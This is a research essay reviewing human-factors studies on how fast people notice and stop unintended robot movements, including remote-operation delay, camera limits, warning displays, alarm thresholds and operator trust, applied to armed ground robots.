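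Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, measured how long people took to reach a stop button, excluding the time they took to notice the robot's motion and decide to stop it. Twelve men aged 21 to 30 each held a dummy pendant and kept three fingers on a touch pad while an industrial robot repeated a task. When the robot moved erratically, they released the pad and hit the stop button, and a timer recorded the interval between the release and the press. Each man tested each combination of ten button positions and two button sizes three times, for a total of 60 reaches.

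Average reach times ranged from 0.110 to 0.169 seconds. Buttons on the front of the pendant were the fastest to reach, apparently because the hand could move straight to them. The 1-inch button was quicker than the half-inch button in every position, but by only 10 milliseconds on average. Fitts' law, with the usual constant, predicts that doubling the button's size should save at least 50 milliseconds on any reach longer than an inch. Perhaps the men could slap a raised button without aiming carefully, so its width mattered less.

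Collins recommended putting the button on the front and making it wider than half an inch. This is sensible and cheap, but it doesn't save much distance. The best and worst combinations differed by 59 milliseconds. In that time, an arm moving at 25 cm a second travels 1.5 cm, and a vehicle moving at 5 mph, the speed of the SWORDS robot, travels about 13 cm.

Whether the person can reach the emergency stop at all matters much more. For Helander and Karwan's study, the principal investigator spent six working days interviewing and observing two operators who ran welding robots at a computer-cabinet factory. About 30 times a day, an operator interrupted the robot and stood near the arm to clean its welding tip. He could choose a fairly safe place to stand, but couldn't reach the emergency stop from there.

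A robot keeps moving for a short time after someone presses the stop button. In *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor*, Etherton (1987) also counts the time the controller takes to react and the time the brakes take to stop the arm. His main concern was that the arm could crush a programmer against a fixed object, where a few extra centimetres could be fatal. For a vehicle, braking matters more as speed rises, because doubling the speed doubles the distance covered while a person reacts but roughly quadruples the braking distance.

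### How far the arm travels

The Japanese limit of 14 cm a second came from an experiment that Sugimoto and colleagues published in 1984. Participants pressed a pendant button that should have raised the robot's arm, but the arm moved toward them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button. The participants were seven male students, three women and one person whom Helander and Karwan list only as "aged".

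The participants took 0.53 seconds on average to stop the arm. Sugimoto and colleagues allowed for slower people by adding two standard deviations, which gave 1.42 seconds. At 14 cm a second, the arm would travel about 20 cm in that time. They assumed a programmer would have their face 20 to 30 cm from the robot to see the work clearly, so the arm should stop just before hitting anyone who tried to stop it.

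This leaves almost no margin at 20 cm, and the allowance for slow people is less generous than it seems. The times must have been skewed, probably with many quick responses and a few very slow ones, because a bell curve with this average and spread would put about 12% of them below zero. A bell curve would also put about 2% of the times above 1.42 seconds, but with skewed times the share could easily have been larger.

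It is also unclear how the participants stopped the arm. Helander and colleagues write that participants pushed a stop button, while Helander and Karwan write that they released a button they were already pressing. If participants only had to let go, the 0.53 seconds includes hardly any hand movement, and reaching for a separate stop button would take longer.

The same response times show how much the choice of speed limit matters.

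| Speed limit | Proposed by | Travel in 0.53 seconds | Travel in 1.42 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cm/s | Japanese guidance | 7 cm | 20 cm |
| 15 cm/s | Underwriters Laboratories | 8 cm | 21 cm |
| 25 cm/s | American and international standards | 13 cm | 36 cm |

At 25 cm a second, the arm would hit a person who responds slowly, even if it started 30 cm away. At 5 mph, a vehicle would travel 1.2 metres in 0.53 seconds and 3.2 metres in 1.42 seconds, not counting braking distance or any delay in the radio link.

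Helander and colleagues tested faster speeds in a small pilot experiment. Nine men aged 20 to 60 watched an arm move back and forth between a starting point and a target, and had to hit a palm-sized button if the arm went past the target. The researchers measured the overrun distance, or how far the arm travelled beyond the point where it should have stopped.

| Arm speed | Average overrun | Approximate reaction time |
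|---|---|---|
| 15 cm/s | 6 cm | 400 milliseconds |
| 25 cm/s | 7.5 cm | 310 milliseconds |
| 45 cm/s | 10.9 cm | 250 milliseconds |

The men reacted faster when the arm moved faster, so tripling its speed less than doubled the overrun. Helander and colleagues attribute this to faster movements being easier to see. The overrun was about 3.5 cm plus the distance the arm covers in 0.16 seconds, which supports a more specific explanation. The arm may have had to move a few centimetres past the target before anyone could tell that it had not stopped, and a fast arm covers those centimetres sooner.

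If this is right, people might take several seconds to notice a very slow movement. An arm moving at 1 cm a second would need about 3.5 seconds to travel 3.5 cm. The delay would usually be harmless with an arm but less so with a gun, because a barrel only a few degrees off its line may already point at someone. The idea is based on data from nine men and speeds no lower than 15 cm a second, so it is only a plausible guess.

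The task in the pilot was also easy, because the men knew exactly where the arm should stop, had nothing else to do, and had practised on two overruns. Sugimoto's participants were slower on average, possibly because the movement contradicted the command they had just given. Robot operators are more often in the same position as Sugimoto's participants, since they have usually just given the robot a command.

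### Light, attention and missed movements

Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance*, tested conditions closer to a real workplace. Five students and four industrial workers watched for unexpected robot movements while doing another task. He varied the light, the noise, the contrast between the robot and its background, the arm's speed, and how much attention the other task needed. The movements began either in the centre or at the edge of a person's view.

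Speed and the demands of the other task had an important effect on the overrun, the distance the arm travelled before people stopped it. The overrun was also longer when the movement began at the edge of people's view or when the light was very dim (10 lux). Increasing the light above 100 lux made no difference. Beauchamp found that dim light and low contrast added more to the overrun at higher speeds, which suggests that some of these conditions increase each other's effects. He does not list noise among the factors that lengthened the overrun.

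A soldier reloading a robot's gun at night could face all these problems at once. The light is poor, the turret may be the same colour as everything around it, and she is looking at the ammunition instead of the barrel. An operator indoors has better light, but the picture from the robot's camera may be just as dark. Beauchamp's finding about attention probably matters most to the operator, because driving and aiming are much more demanding than watching.

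Beauchamp used his results to build an equation that predicts the overrun distance, and concluded that the speed limit for working near a robot should be 17 cm a second instead of 25. Like Sugimoto, he assumed that people keep 20 to 30 cm away. At 20 cm, the lower speed gives a person about 1.2 seconds to stop the arm instead of 0.8. This still would not protect the slowest people in Sugimoto's experiment, since the arm would travel 24 cm in the 1.42 seconds they took to stop it. Beauchamp recommended the lower limit only for robots without dead-man switches, which stop the machine when the operator lets go.

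His advice does not seem to have changed the usual limit. More than 30 years later, *Expectable Motion Unit* (Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues, 2021) describes 25 cm a second as the general safety limit for teaching movements to robots that work alongside people. That limit may still be reasonable if a robot has other protections, but the stop-time experiments do not support relying on it alone.

An average overrun distance can also leave out the most dangerous cases, because a person who never notices a movement never presses the button and so has no reaction time to include. An operator who stops nine movements in 0.4 seconds each and misses the tenth has an excellent average, even though the missed movement may kill someone. In *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast*, Etherton and Sneckenberger therefore counted missed movements as well as measuring overruns, which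 is a better design for judging safety. Nine men aged 20 to 30, none of whom worked as robot programmers or maintainers, watched an arm at several slow speeds and pressed a button when it passed its expected stopping point.

### Misjudging a slow or stationary robot

People can also stand too close to a robot to react in time if something goes wrong. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment by the Japanese researcher Nagamachi, who asked students to stand at the closest distance they thought safe while a robot arm approached. The median distance was 1.3 cm when the arm moved at 14 cm a second and 19.5 cm when it moved at 46 cm a second.

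These distances leave very little time to react. The slow arm would have covered 1.3 cm in less than a tenth of a second, too short for anyone to see a problem and press a button. The fast arm would have covered 19.5 cm in 0.42 seconds, which is less than the average response time in Sugimoto's experiment. The students seem to have judged the slow arm harmless, but they lost more safety by standing closer to it than they gained from its lower speed.

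In another of Nagamachi's experiments, the robot dropped a part under its arm and paused for up to four seconds. Students judged it completely safe to pick up the part during a pause of three or four seconds, whatever the arm's speed. Nagamachi thought they were wrong and that the robot should have been switched off. Helander and Karwan were less sure, because students in a university laboratory may assume that nobody will let the robot hurt them. The same objection applies to the distances, although an experienced soldier can become just as comfortable after working beside a robot for months without an accident.

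A stationary robot is especially easy to misread. It may have finished its work, broken down, or reached a pause in its program, or someone may have pressed the pause control or the emergency stop. Helander and Karwan note that even experienced operators struggle to tell these causes apart and to know when it is safe to approach. Soldiers unloading a semi-autonomous vehicle could have the same difficulty, since the vehicle might look identical whether its motors are off or its software is waiting for the path to clear.

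### Startle, freezing and the wrong control

Researchers who measure reaction time usually assume that a person who notices the danger responds correctly. In a Swedish study of 15 accidents involving 270 robots over two and a half years, pushing the wrong control was a common cause. A person who makes this mistake starts the unintended movement herself, and may then have to find the right control while the robot moves toward her.

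Conditions at the factory in Helander and Karwan's study made such mistakes more likely. Its two models of welding robot came from the same manufacturer, but their pendants had different layouts and their arms moved differently, which confused the operators. The keys on the newer pendant also gave no feedback, so operators could not feel whether a press had registered. If the robot was slow to respond, an operator might press again or try another key. Soldiers who switch between makes of robot with different controls probably face similar problems.

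A sudden movement can also make a person flinch or freeze. Kirschner and colleagues asked 29 people to take a quiz on a tablet while a robot arm moved nearby. The arm then approached and stopped at one of six distances, from 25 cm in front of the tablet to its edge. It moved at 25 cm a second in one set of approaches and at 55 to 100 cm a second in the other. Two people independently checked videos of the sessions for signs of startle or surprise, and their judgments agreed closely.

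The first approach, which participants did not expect, produced significantly more reactions than the later ones. This is the most useful result for armed robots, because an operator would usually have no warning of an unintended movement either. Kirschner and colleagues excluded the first approach from their reaction rates for each speed and distance, because they wanted to study people who knew that the robot would approach. Their rates therefore probably understate how often an unexpected movement would startle someone.

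Not all the reactions were dangerous. Kirschner and colleagues counted raised eyebrows, blinks and relieved smiles as well as shoulder jerks, frozen bodies and sudden movements of the head or trunk. They did not ask anyone to stop the robot, so the experiment cannot show whether startled people would have been slower to press a stop button.

They then made the arm slow down as it got closer, aiming to keep reactions to 15% of approaches or less, and tested this on another eleven people. They report that this met the target at five of the six distances, although one of the two people rating the videos counted 19% at one of those five. At the closest distance, 25% to 50% of approaches still produced a reaction, even with a speed limit of 3 cm a second. Slowing a robot down gives people more time to respond, but may not stop them from flinching when it comes within a few centimetres of their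 hands.

A flinch could help a soldier beside a vehicle if it moves her out of the way, or hurt her if it makes her jump back into the path of the tracks. A remote operator is in no physical danger from the robot, so she may be less likely to flinch, but a loud alarm or a sudden lurch on the screen might still startle her. If her thumb is on the drive stick, she could push it further instead of letting go.

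Newer research tends to measure how people feel near a robot instead of how quickly they can stop it. In *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction* (2025), Haney, Ammons and Choi had 56 people work opposite a simulated arm in virtual reality. Each participant moved five blue objects to a tray while the arm moved five red ones, and repeated the task 27 times with different combinations of arm size, speed and number of joints.

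People reported more surprise and fear when the virtual arm moved faster, but the ratings stayed low. On a scale from 1 to 6, average surprise rose from 1.19 at the slowest speed to 1.65 at the fastest, and fear rose from 1.18 to 1.67. The arm's speed did not significantly affect how quickly people moved their hands or finished the task. Haney and colleagues conclude that people felt safe even at speeds above the limits in current standards. But the participants knew that a virtual arm could not hit them, which may explain much of their calm.

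The same researchers also studied a mobile robot, which is closer to a military vehicle. *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot* varied the height of the robot's shelves, its speed and its path, and examined how safe people felt and how they behaved around it. This could help predict how much space soldiers will leave around a moving vehicle, but not how long they would take to stop it.

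In the virtual-reality experiment by Haney and colleagues, surprise and fear fell and trust rose as people repeated the task. These changes were reasonable because the arm behaved normally in all 27 trials. A sudden wrong movement in the last trial could have shown whether people who had become comfortable with the arm were slower to stop it.

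## Why remote operation makes unintended movement harder to catch

People watching a robot arm directly stopped it in about half a second. A remote operator would probably need longer, because the camera doesn't show some movements and the link delays both the picture and the stop command.

### What the camera leaves out

A camera shows the operator only part of the scene. *Human-Robot Interface* (Chen, Haas and colleagues, 2006), a US Army review of research on robot operators, describes a robot that got stuck on a metal rod in the ruins of the World Trade Center. Its operator could not tell from the video what was wrong.

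A narrow view also makes it harder to judge the vehicle's speed and the time left before a collision. A wider view helps drivers turn and find their way, but fitting more of the scene on the screen reduces detail and can cause motion sickness. A wider view also makes small movements less obvious. On a screen 1,000 pixels wide, a turret that swings five degrees shifts the picture by about 100 pixels if the camera covers 50 degrees, but by only about 50 pixels if it covers 100 degrees. However, the wider picture is more likely to include the person the gun is turning towards.

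Slow forward movement is even harder to see, because a flat picture compresses depth and the low cameras on ground robots compress it further. If a robot creeps 10 centimetres towards a wall five metres away, the wall grows by only 2% on the screen. Stereo video from two cameras can restore some depth, but the results are mixed. Chen and colleagues cite a driving study in which it reduced the number of obstacles people hit, and a study of ship's cranes in which it did not improve depth perception. It can also increase motion sickness and stress.

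Slopes can be invisible on an operator's video feed. At Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, operators mistook evenly sloping ground for level ground and discovered the error when their vehicles rolled over. An operator who cannot see a slope has no reason to expect a parked robot to slide. Researchers later tested a display that shows how far the robot is tilting relative to gravity. Operators who used it chose flatter routes and finished sooner, though its designers cautioned that it may help only in confusing surroundings and stressful operations.

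The operator also can't feel the vehicle start to move or hear the turret motor. Some civilian systems partly replace these cues. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) describes cars in Las Vegas that people drive from an operations centre. Microphones outside the car send traffic noise to the driver's headphones, and the screen shows acceleration and braking forces. A microphone beside a turret motor might be a cheap way to tell an operator that the gun is turning, but this idea seems to be untested.

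### Which part is moving

When the picture slides to the left, something has turned to the right, but the operator may not be able to tell what from the picture alone. The table is derived from geometry, for a robot with one camera fixed to the hull and another on the turret.

| What happens | Hull camera's picture | Turret camera's picture |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle turns right with the turret locked | Slides left | Slides left |
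| Only the turret turns right | Stays still | Slides left |
| Only the turret camera pans right | Stays still | Slides left |
| The vehicle turns right while a stabiliser keeps the gun on its target | Slides left | Stays still |

An operator with only the turret camera cannot tell the first three cases apart unless she can see part of the robot in the frame or notices how nearby objects shift. Even with both cameras, a panning camera looks the same as a turning gun. Software could distinguish the two by displaying the measured angle of the turret relative to the hull.

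Chen and colleagues report that people searched better with a camera they could turn independently of the robot, but such a camera also means the picture can move even when the robot is still. People also tend to miss changes in a scene when the view switches from one camera to another, so a gunner who switches to the driving camera and back may not notice that the barrel has shifted.

Operators who ride in a vehicle have to deal with their own motion too. In a US Army demonstration, operators steering robots from a moving command vehicle tended to over-steer when the vehicle turned one way and the robot had to turn the other. The soldiers at Fort Carson also commanded their robots from inside armoured vehicles, so they may have had a similar problem when those vehicles were moving.

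### Frame rate

A video link has limited capacity, and a weak link may deliver fewer pictures a second. *Review of Low Frame Rate Effects on Human Performance* (Chen and Thropp, 2007) surveyed more than 50 studies and found strong support for a threshold of about 15 pictures a second for many tasks. Performance was worse but still acceptable at about 10.

Operators can drive a robot using video with a low frame rate if they have time. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues review, operators did not make significantly more navigation errors at 2 frames per second than at 16, but they took longer to finish the course at low frame rates. Slowing down is a sensible way to cope, but an operator cannot choose the speed of a movement she did not order. A turret turning at 30 degrees per second moves 2 degrees between frames at 15 frames per second. At 2 frames per second it moves 15 degrees,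 so the first frame in which the gun has moved might already show it pointing at somebody.

When the link weakens, the designer has to give up frame rate, sharpness or shades of grey. Sharpness may matter most for identifying a distant target, but a blurry picture that updates quickly is probably better for noticing that the turret has started to turn.

### Delay

People can detect delays as short as 10 to 20 milliseconds in virtual environments, though delays that short do not necessarily affect their driving. *Effects of simulated time delay on teleoperators’ performance in inter-urban conditions* compared delays of 50, 150 and 250 milliseconds. Collision frequency differed by 8% between the two shorter delays, but the difference was not statistically significant, and neither braking nor swerving changed significantly. Participants found the 250-millisecond delay more demanding on almost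 every measure.

Other experiments found that shorter delays impaired performance. Chen and colleagues cite a driving simulation in which a delay of 170 milliseconds significantly worsened control of the vehicle. In a pointing task, raising the delay from 8.3 to 225 milliseconds increased movement times by 64% and errors by 214%. But people in another study could track a target in three dimensions with no loss of performance until the delay passed one second. The tasks differ too much to set a single safe limit, but precise, fast corrections are impaired first as delay increases.

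NC State (2017) reports a test with delays closer to those of a poor military link. Twenty-two people steered a remote-controlled car around a course eight times, under four different delays between 400 milliseconds and one second. Longer delays led to slower runs and more mistakes, such as steering off the course.

A recent test with a full-sized car suggests that a fast network does not eliminate lag. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) recorded the steering the driver commanded and the steering the car carried out over about 250 seconds. The lag was generally low but reached 750 milliseconds, partly because the steering mechanism takes time to respond. The researchers judged the system safe below 20 km/h. At that speed the car travels about four metres in 750 milliseconds, so their judgement seems reasonable only where the driver has plenty of clear road.

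Variable delay is often worse than a longer constant one, because the operator cannot learn when to expect a response. In a simulated driving task, Davis, Smyth and McDowell (2009), in *Mitigating the Effects of Time Lag on Driving Performance*, found that variability significantly reduced performance. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work with the same pattern and takes variability into account when measuring networks. The variation can be large. In *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025), a paralysed participant drove a real car remotely through a brain-computer interface. On one course the lag averaged 1.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.53 seconds, so a two-second lag would not have been unusual.

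An operator can get used to a delay and still learn too late that a robot's turret is moving, so users' comfort is a poor guide to whether a delay is safe. In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), people who controlled robots across the Pacific found the distant robot less responsive, but the delay did not bother them much.

These experiments mostly measured how well people carried out intended movements. They show that delay makes control worse, but they did not measure how long an operator takes to catch a movement that nobody ordered.

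### When an old command looks like a fault

Suppose an operator pushes the turret stick left for 0.3 seconds and lets go. If her command and the returning picture together take half a second, she sees the turret start to turn 0.2 seconds after releasing the stick. It seems to be moving by itself, although she commanded the movement.

The opposite mistake, taking a fault for the late result of her own command, is more dangerous. If a short circuit starts the turret just after the operator releases the stick, she may wait for it to stop by itself. If the delay is always half a second, she can learn that any movement continuing much longer than that is wrong. If it varies between 0.2 and 1 second, she has to wait a full second to be sure, and a turret turning at 30 degrees a second swings another 30 degrees in that time. Orders to the SWORDS robots sometimes arrived up to eight seconds late,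 which would have made this judgement almost impossible.

Psychologists call the feeling of controlling an action and its effects the "sense of agency". Ismail and Shimada (2016), in *‘Robot’ Hand Illusion under Delayed Visual Feedback*, had 16 students move one hand in a sensor glove while they watched a computer-generated hand copy it. The students felt strongly that they were causing the movement when the delay was 90 or 190 milliseconds. The feeling was weaker from 290 to 490 milliseconds and was gone at 590. By this measure, an operator with a half-second delay would hardly feel that she was moving the turret, even when the system was working correctly.

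People who lose the sense of controlling a movement do not necessarily attribute it to someone else. In *Effect of Distorted Visual Feedback on the Sense of Agency*, Farrer, Bouchereau and colleagues (2008) showed people their own hand movements on a screen, altered the timing or direction, and asked whose movements they were seeing. Participants attributed the movements to the experimenter only when the direction was badly wrong. *A multi-dimensional framework for prosthetic embodiment* describes another experiment in which people still claimed movements as their own at delays of up to 1,100 milliseconds. *Sense of agency at a gaze-contingent display with jittery temporal delay* tested eye movements with irregular delays. As the delay grew, people answered "self" less often and more often said the movement was delayed.

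If these results apply to turrets, operators are more likely to mistake a real fault for lag than to mistake lag for a fault. A fault would be hardest to catch if it turned the gun in the direction the operator had just ordered, and should be much more obvious if it turned the gun the other way. However, the participants were moving their own hands or eyes in a laboratory, and a soldier who has heard that "the robot moves by itself" might well mistake lag for a fault.

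A link that suddenly gets faster can also mislead an operator. *Different contributions of efferent and reafferent feedback to sensorimotor temporal recalibration* describes how people got used to a flash that followed their button press by 135 milliseconds. When the researchers removed the delay, the flash seemed to come before the press. *Effect before Cause* reports a similar reversal with sounds. An operator who has spent the morning on a slow link might therefore feel that the turret moved before she touched the stick. The illusion appeared at test delays of a few hundredths of a second, shorter than those of most video links, so it is probably minor compared with lag itself.

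Operators can also cause unintended movements by reacting to a delay. When the delay is unpredictable, they tend to over-steer and repeat commands, according to Chen and colleagues. A driver who sees no response to "turn left" may push the stick again, and the robot then turns twice as far as she wanted.

### How far the robot travels

Shay illustrates the effect of delay with a robot that moves through a tunnel at three feet a second while its operator controls it by satellite from another continent. The video takes a quarter of a second to reach her and her command takes another quarter of a second to return, so the robot travels 18 inches before the command arrives.

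The example assumes she decides instantly. If she took 0.53 seconds, the average in Sugimoto's experiment with a robot arm, the robot would travel about three feet. With the 1.42 seconds he allowed for slower people, it would travel almost six feet. Shay's delay comes from satellites 22,300 miles above the Earth. Starlink satellites orbit only a few hundred miles up, so the signal spends far less time in space, though the cameras, video compression and ground networks still add delay.

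A fuller calculation also includes braking:

stopping distance = speed × (video delay + human time + command delay) + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

Suppose a robot moves at 2 metres a second, its turret turns at 30 degrees a second, its brakes slow it by 4 metres a second every second, and each delay is 0.25 seconds. These values are assumptions for this example, but the two human times are again Sugimoto's.

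| | 0.53-second response | 1.42-second response |
|---|---|---|
| Travel during the video delay | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |
| Travel while the operator responds | 1.06 m | 2.84 m |
| Travel during the command delay | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |
| Braking | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |
| Total distance | about 2.6 m | about 4.3 m |
| Turret's turn before braking | about 31° | about 58° |

The link adds one metre in either case. That could easily matter to a technician standing beside the tracks, though it may not in an open field. The turret is more worrying because, at 100 metres from the gun, a turn of 31 degrees sweeps the line of fire across about 54 metres, and a turn of 58 degrees sweeps it across about 100 metres.

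The distance travelled depends heavily on the ground. On a 20-degree downhill slope, gravity would cancel most of the assumed braking, and the robot would need about three metres instead of half a metre to stop after the command arrived. A robot starting from rest would travel a little less than the table suggests because it takes time to reach full speed. But the operator would probably respond later, because the robot's slow first few centimetres of movement are the hardest to see on a screen.

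### Showing commanded and actual movement together

The most direct aid is a display with two pointers, one for the turret angle the operator has commanded and one for the angle a sensor measures. If the pointers separate, something is wrong. Control stations typically already show the commands sent to the robot and its condition, so many of the parts needed for this display exist.

The display should compare each measurement with the command the robot had received when the measurement was taken. Comparing a delayed measurement with the latest command can make ordinary movement look like a fault. Matching them correctly requires accurate time stamps from both ends of the link.

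*Motion Comparator* (2024) describes a tool that engineers use to inspect robots by plotting an operator's hand movements against those of a robot arm. The plot helped a roboticist find the moments when the arm could no longer follow the hand, for instance because the arm would have hit itself. He was reviewing recordings and had time to study them, but an operator in combat would need a much simpler tool.

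Predictive displays address the delay itself. *Methods for UGV teleoperation with high latency communications* (Witus, Hunt and Janicki, 2011) describes two displays that show where a bomb-disposal robot will be once it has carried out its "latent commands", which are commands whose effects have not yet appeared on the operator's screen. One display adds symbols to the video, and the other warps it. The researchers built both and demonstrated them on a PackBot.

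The evidence that prediction helps driving is fairly good. Davis and colleagues found that a predictive display significantly improved simulated driving with constant and variable delays. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues review, people using a display that combined prediction with a three-dimensional view finished 17% sooner and had one-fifth as many collisions. Because the display changed several things at once, prediction may account for only part of the improvement.

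Prediction is a poor way to catch faults because it calculates the robot's position from commands. If a short circuit turns the turret, the predicted turret stays still. Drawing the prediction as symbols over the real video would let the operator see the difference. Warping the video to show the prediction mixes real and predicted movement, which could make the fault harder to recognise. A newer method, described in *Predictive Display for Teleoperation Based on Vector Fields Using Lidar-Camera Fusion* (Sharma, Calder and Rajamani, 2026), generated images that matched the true view far better than delayed video did, but it was tested on recorded drives. Greater realism could even be a disadvantage if the operator forgets that the image is a prediction.

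### Automatic detection

Software can compare an operator's commands with the navigation video faster than a person can. Witus and colleagues programmed an emergency stop for the PackBot that activated when the two were out of phase. The published summary gives no figures for how often the emergency stop halted the robot correctly or needlessly.

A detector on the robot would be faster than one at the operator's end because it would not have to wait for the link. If it detected within 0.1 seconds (an assumed figure) that a turret was turning without a command, the gun would have turned 3 degrees instead of 31. It could also use the turret's angle sensor, which is a much simpler input than video.

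Research shows that camera-based detection works but makes mistakes. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) describes a system trained on 3,700 images from a robot arm to flag images that looked too different from normal ones. The researchers set its threshold using 692 more images, a fifth of them abnormal. When the arm reached for a door handle, the system detected a hand in the way, but on another occasion it missed the arm colliding with the handle. In *Multimodal Anomaly Detection for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), Ribeiro, Antypas and colleagues found that video alone was effective and that adding other inputs, including readings from the robot's internal sensors, improved detection.

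The main drawback of automatic detection is false alarms. A detector that checks the turret ten times a second and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks would stop the gun needlessly 3.6 times an hour. Chen and colleagues cite field studies in which ground robots failed every 6 to 20 hours, so there would be about 22 to 72 false stops for each real failure, even if every failure were an unintended movement. Requiring several abnormal readings in a row would reduce false stops, but the turret would turn further before the detector stopped a real unintended movement.

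Comparing commands with movement also misses some unintended movements. If the operator brushes the stick, the robot moves as commanded and the two pointers agree. They also agree if she has forgotten that automatic tracking is on, because the turret is correctly following the software's commands. She could see either mistake only if the display showed who or what sent the command.

### Warnings by sound and touch

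An operator watching the driving camera may miss a warning beside the gun camera's picture, but she can feel a vibration on her wrist wherever she is looking. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment at a drone control station in which people reacted faster to wrist vibrations than to visual alerts. Sound also attracts attention quickly, but it can distract the operator from what she is watching, and she has to deal with it at once, before she forgets it.

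A warning is only as reliable as the detector that triggers it, and it should indicate which part of the robot is moving. A general buzz might make the operator brake when it is the turret that is moving unintentionally. If there are too many false warnings, the operator would also learn to ignore them.

Touch cues can make delay harder to notice. In *Sensory Manipulation as a Countermeasure to Robot Teleoperation Delays* (2023), researchers gave people artificial touch cues while they operated a robot with delayed video. With one arrangement of the cues, the visual delay seemed significantly shorter to people, and one participant estimated a 750-millisecond delay at 100 milliseconds. This may make the work more comfortable, but a robot moving at 2 metres a second travels 1.5 metres in 750 milliseconds, and an operator who thinks the delay is 100 milliseconds would allow for only 20 centimetres.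 Showing the operator the measured delay, as the screens in the Las Vegas cars do, would reduce this risk.

### An observer beside the robot

A person beside the robot can see its movements directly and can also recognise a mistaken command that a sensor would not flag. The best figures come from the Las Vegas cars, which 25 trainees drove remotely for 14,291.65 kilometres between August 2023 and December 2024 with a safety driver on board. Hans and Adamy counted 183 occasions, about one every 78 kilometres, when the safety driver rightly took over because the remote driver had reacted badly or not at all.

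The figure shows that an observer can catch many errors that a remote driver does not correct in time. It is weaker evidence about machine faults, because Hans and Adamy excluded technical failures. The drivers were also trainees, and interventions became less frequent as they gained experience. They drove in daylight, without rain or snow, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph. Hans works for Vay, which runs the service, though a company has little reason to exaggerate how often its drivers need intervention.

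The safety driver also had pedals and a steering wheel. An observer who has only a radio must first speak a warning, which the operator must then understand before sending the command. At 30 degrees a second, a turret turns another 60 degrees during a two-second warning. Giving the observer a direct way to cut power to the gun seems well worth the trouble during loading, testing and repairs, since someone has to be there anyway. On a combat mission, the observer would have to stand in the danger the robot was meant to keep him out of. A drone overhead can give the operator an outside view without that risk, but its video comes over another delayed link.

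## How trust affects the decision to intervene

An operator who sees a turret start to turn still has to decide whether to stop it. Her trust in the robot affects how often she looks at the turret and how likely she thinks an odd movement is to be a fault.

An operator who trusts the robot too much checks it too rarely and stops it late or not at all, while one who trusts it too little stops it or takes over when nothing is wrong. On a training range, a needless stop is usually the safer mistake. But a robot that halts in the open under fire is an easy target, and it may have a wounded soldier inside. Taking over can also cause the accident the operator feared, because she may drive worse than the software.

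### When a stop is worth its cost

Suppose the operator thinks there is a probability p that a movement is a fault. If she stops the robot and nothing was wrong, the cost is C. If she lets a real fault continue, the cost is H, for harm. On average, stopping costs (1 − p) × C and carrying on costs p × H, so she should stop when

p > C / (C + H)

This is the threshold from signal detection theory, written as a probability.

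On a training range, a needless stop wastes a minute, but failing to stop a turning gun could kill someone. If the harm from a needless stop (C) is 1 and the harm from failing to stop an unintended movement (H) is 99, the threshold for stopping the robot is a 1% chance that the movement is unintended. Under fire, the army could lose the robot by stopping it, so C might be 25, which raises the threshold to about 20%. H also depends on who is nearby. If nobody is within range of the gun and H falls to 4, the threshold is 20% even in training. These values are invented for illustration, and the threshold depends only on the ratio of C to H.

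### How much an alarm is worth

Faults are rare, so most alarms are false even when the detector is good. Suppose one movement in 1,000 is faulty, and the detector sounds an alarm for 95% of faulty movements and 5% of normal ones. In 100,000 movements, it would sound 95 alarms for the 100 faulty movements and 4,995 for the 99,900 normal ones. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 1.9%, would be real.

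That is above the 1% threshold for training and far below the 20% threshold for combat, so the same alarm justifies a stop in training but not in combat. A habit from one setting can therefore be wrong in the other. For example, a crew that has learned in combat to ignore the alarm should stop when a technician is loading the gun behind the line, because a stop there has almost no downside.

Under fire, the operator needs a second sign of trouble to justify a stop, one at least 13 times as likely to accompany a real fault as a false alarm. The gun keeps turning while she looks for it. If she could freeze only the turret and release it a moment later, the harm from a needless stop might fall from 25 to 1 even in combat, and the alarm alone would justify stopping.

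The rule also assumes that stopping always works. If the stop command arrives in time for only half of all faults, the training threshold rises to about 2%, and the alarm alone is no longer quite enough to justify a stop.

Trust affects the calculation because the operator has to estimate how often the robot goes wrong. The table shows what happens if her estimate is inaccurate.

| Her estimate of how often movements are faulty | Chance, in her view, that an alarm is real | In training (threshold 1%) | Under fire (threshold 20%) |
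|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (too much trust) | 0.2% | Carries on, wrongly | Carries on |
| 1 in 1,000 (correct) | 1.9% | Stops | Carries on |
| 1 in 50 (too little trust) | 28% | Stops | Stops, wrongly |

In this example, soldiers make mistakes in training because they trust the robot too much, and in combat because they trust it too little. An instructor who watches them only on the range could miss the ones who will stop the robot needlessly in combat.

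### Complacency

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. An operator who misses a fault is not necessarily complacent. If the turret goes wrong once in 1,000 movements and the driving goes wrong once in 20, she may be right to spend most of her time watching the driving, and she will still miss a turret fault now and then. To show that she was complacent, a researcher has to know how much checking was warranted.

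In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A soldier who drives and shoots is therefore more at risk of complacency than one who only watches the turret. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025), also a review, describes a related pattern called the lumberjack analogy. As automation increases, routine performance improves, but people become much worse at monitoring for failures and reacting to them. If that applies to ground robots, Ukraine's plan for one dispatcher to supervise several vehicles would make ordinary supply runs easier and failures harder to catch.

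The US Army studied a similar overload in the 2000s, when it planned a tank-like vehicle with a crew of three and a ground robot that had no operator of its own. *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) describes the research. A computer model of the crew's workload suggested that the gunner had the most time to spare, but the simulated gunner sometimes stopped gunnery tasks to deal with the robot.

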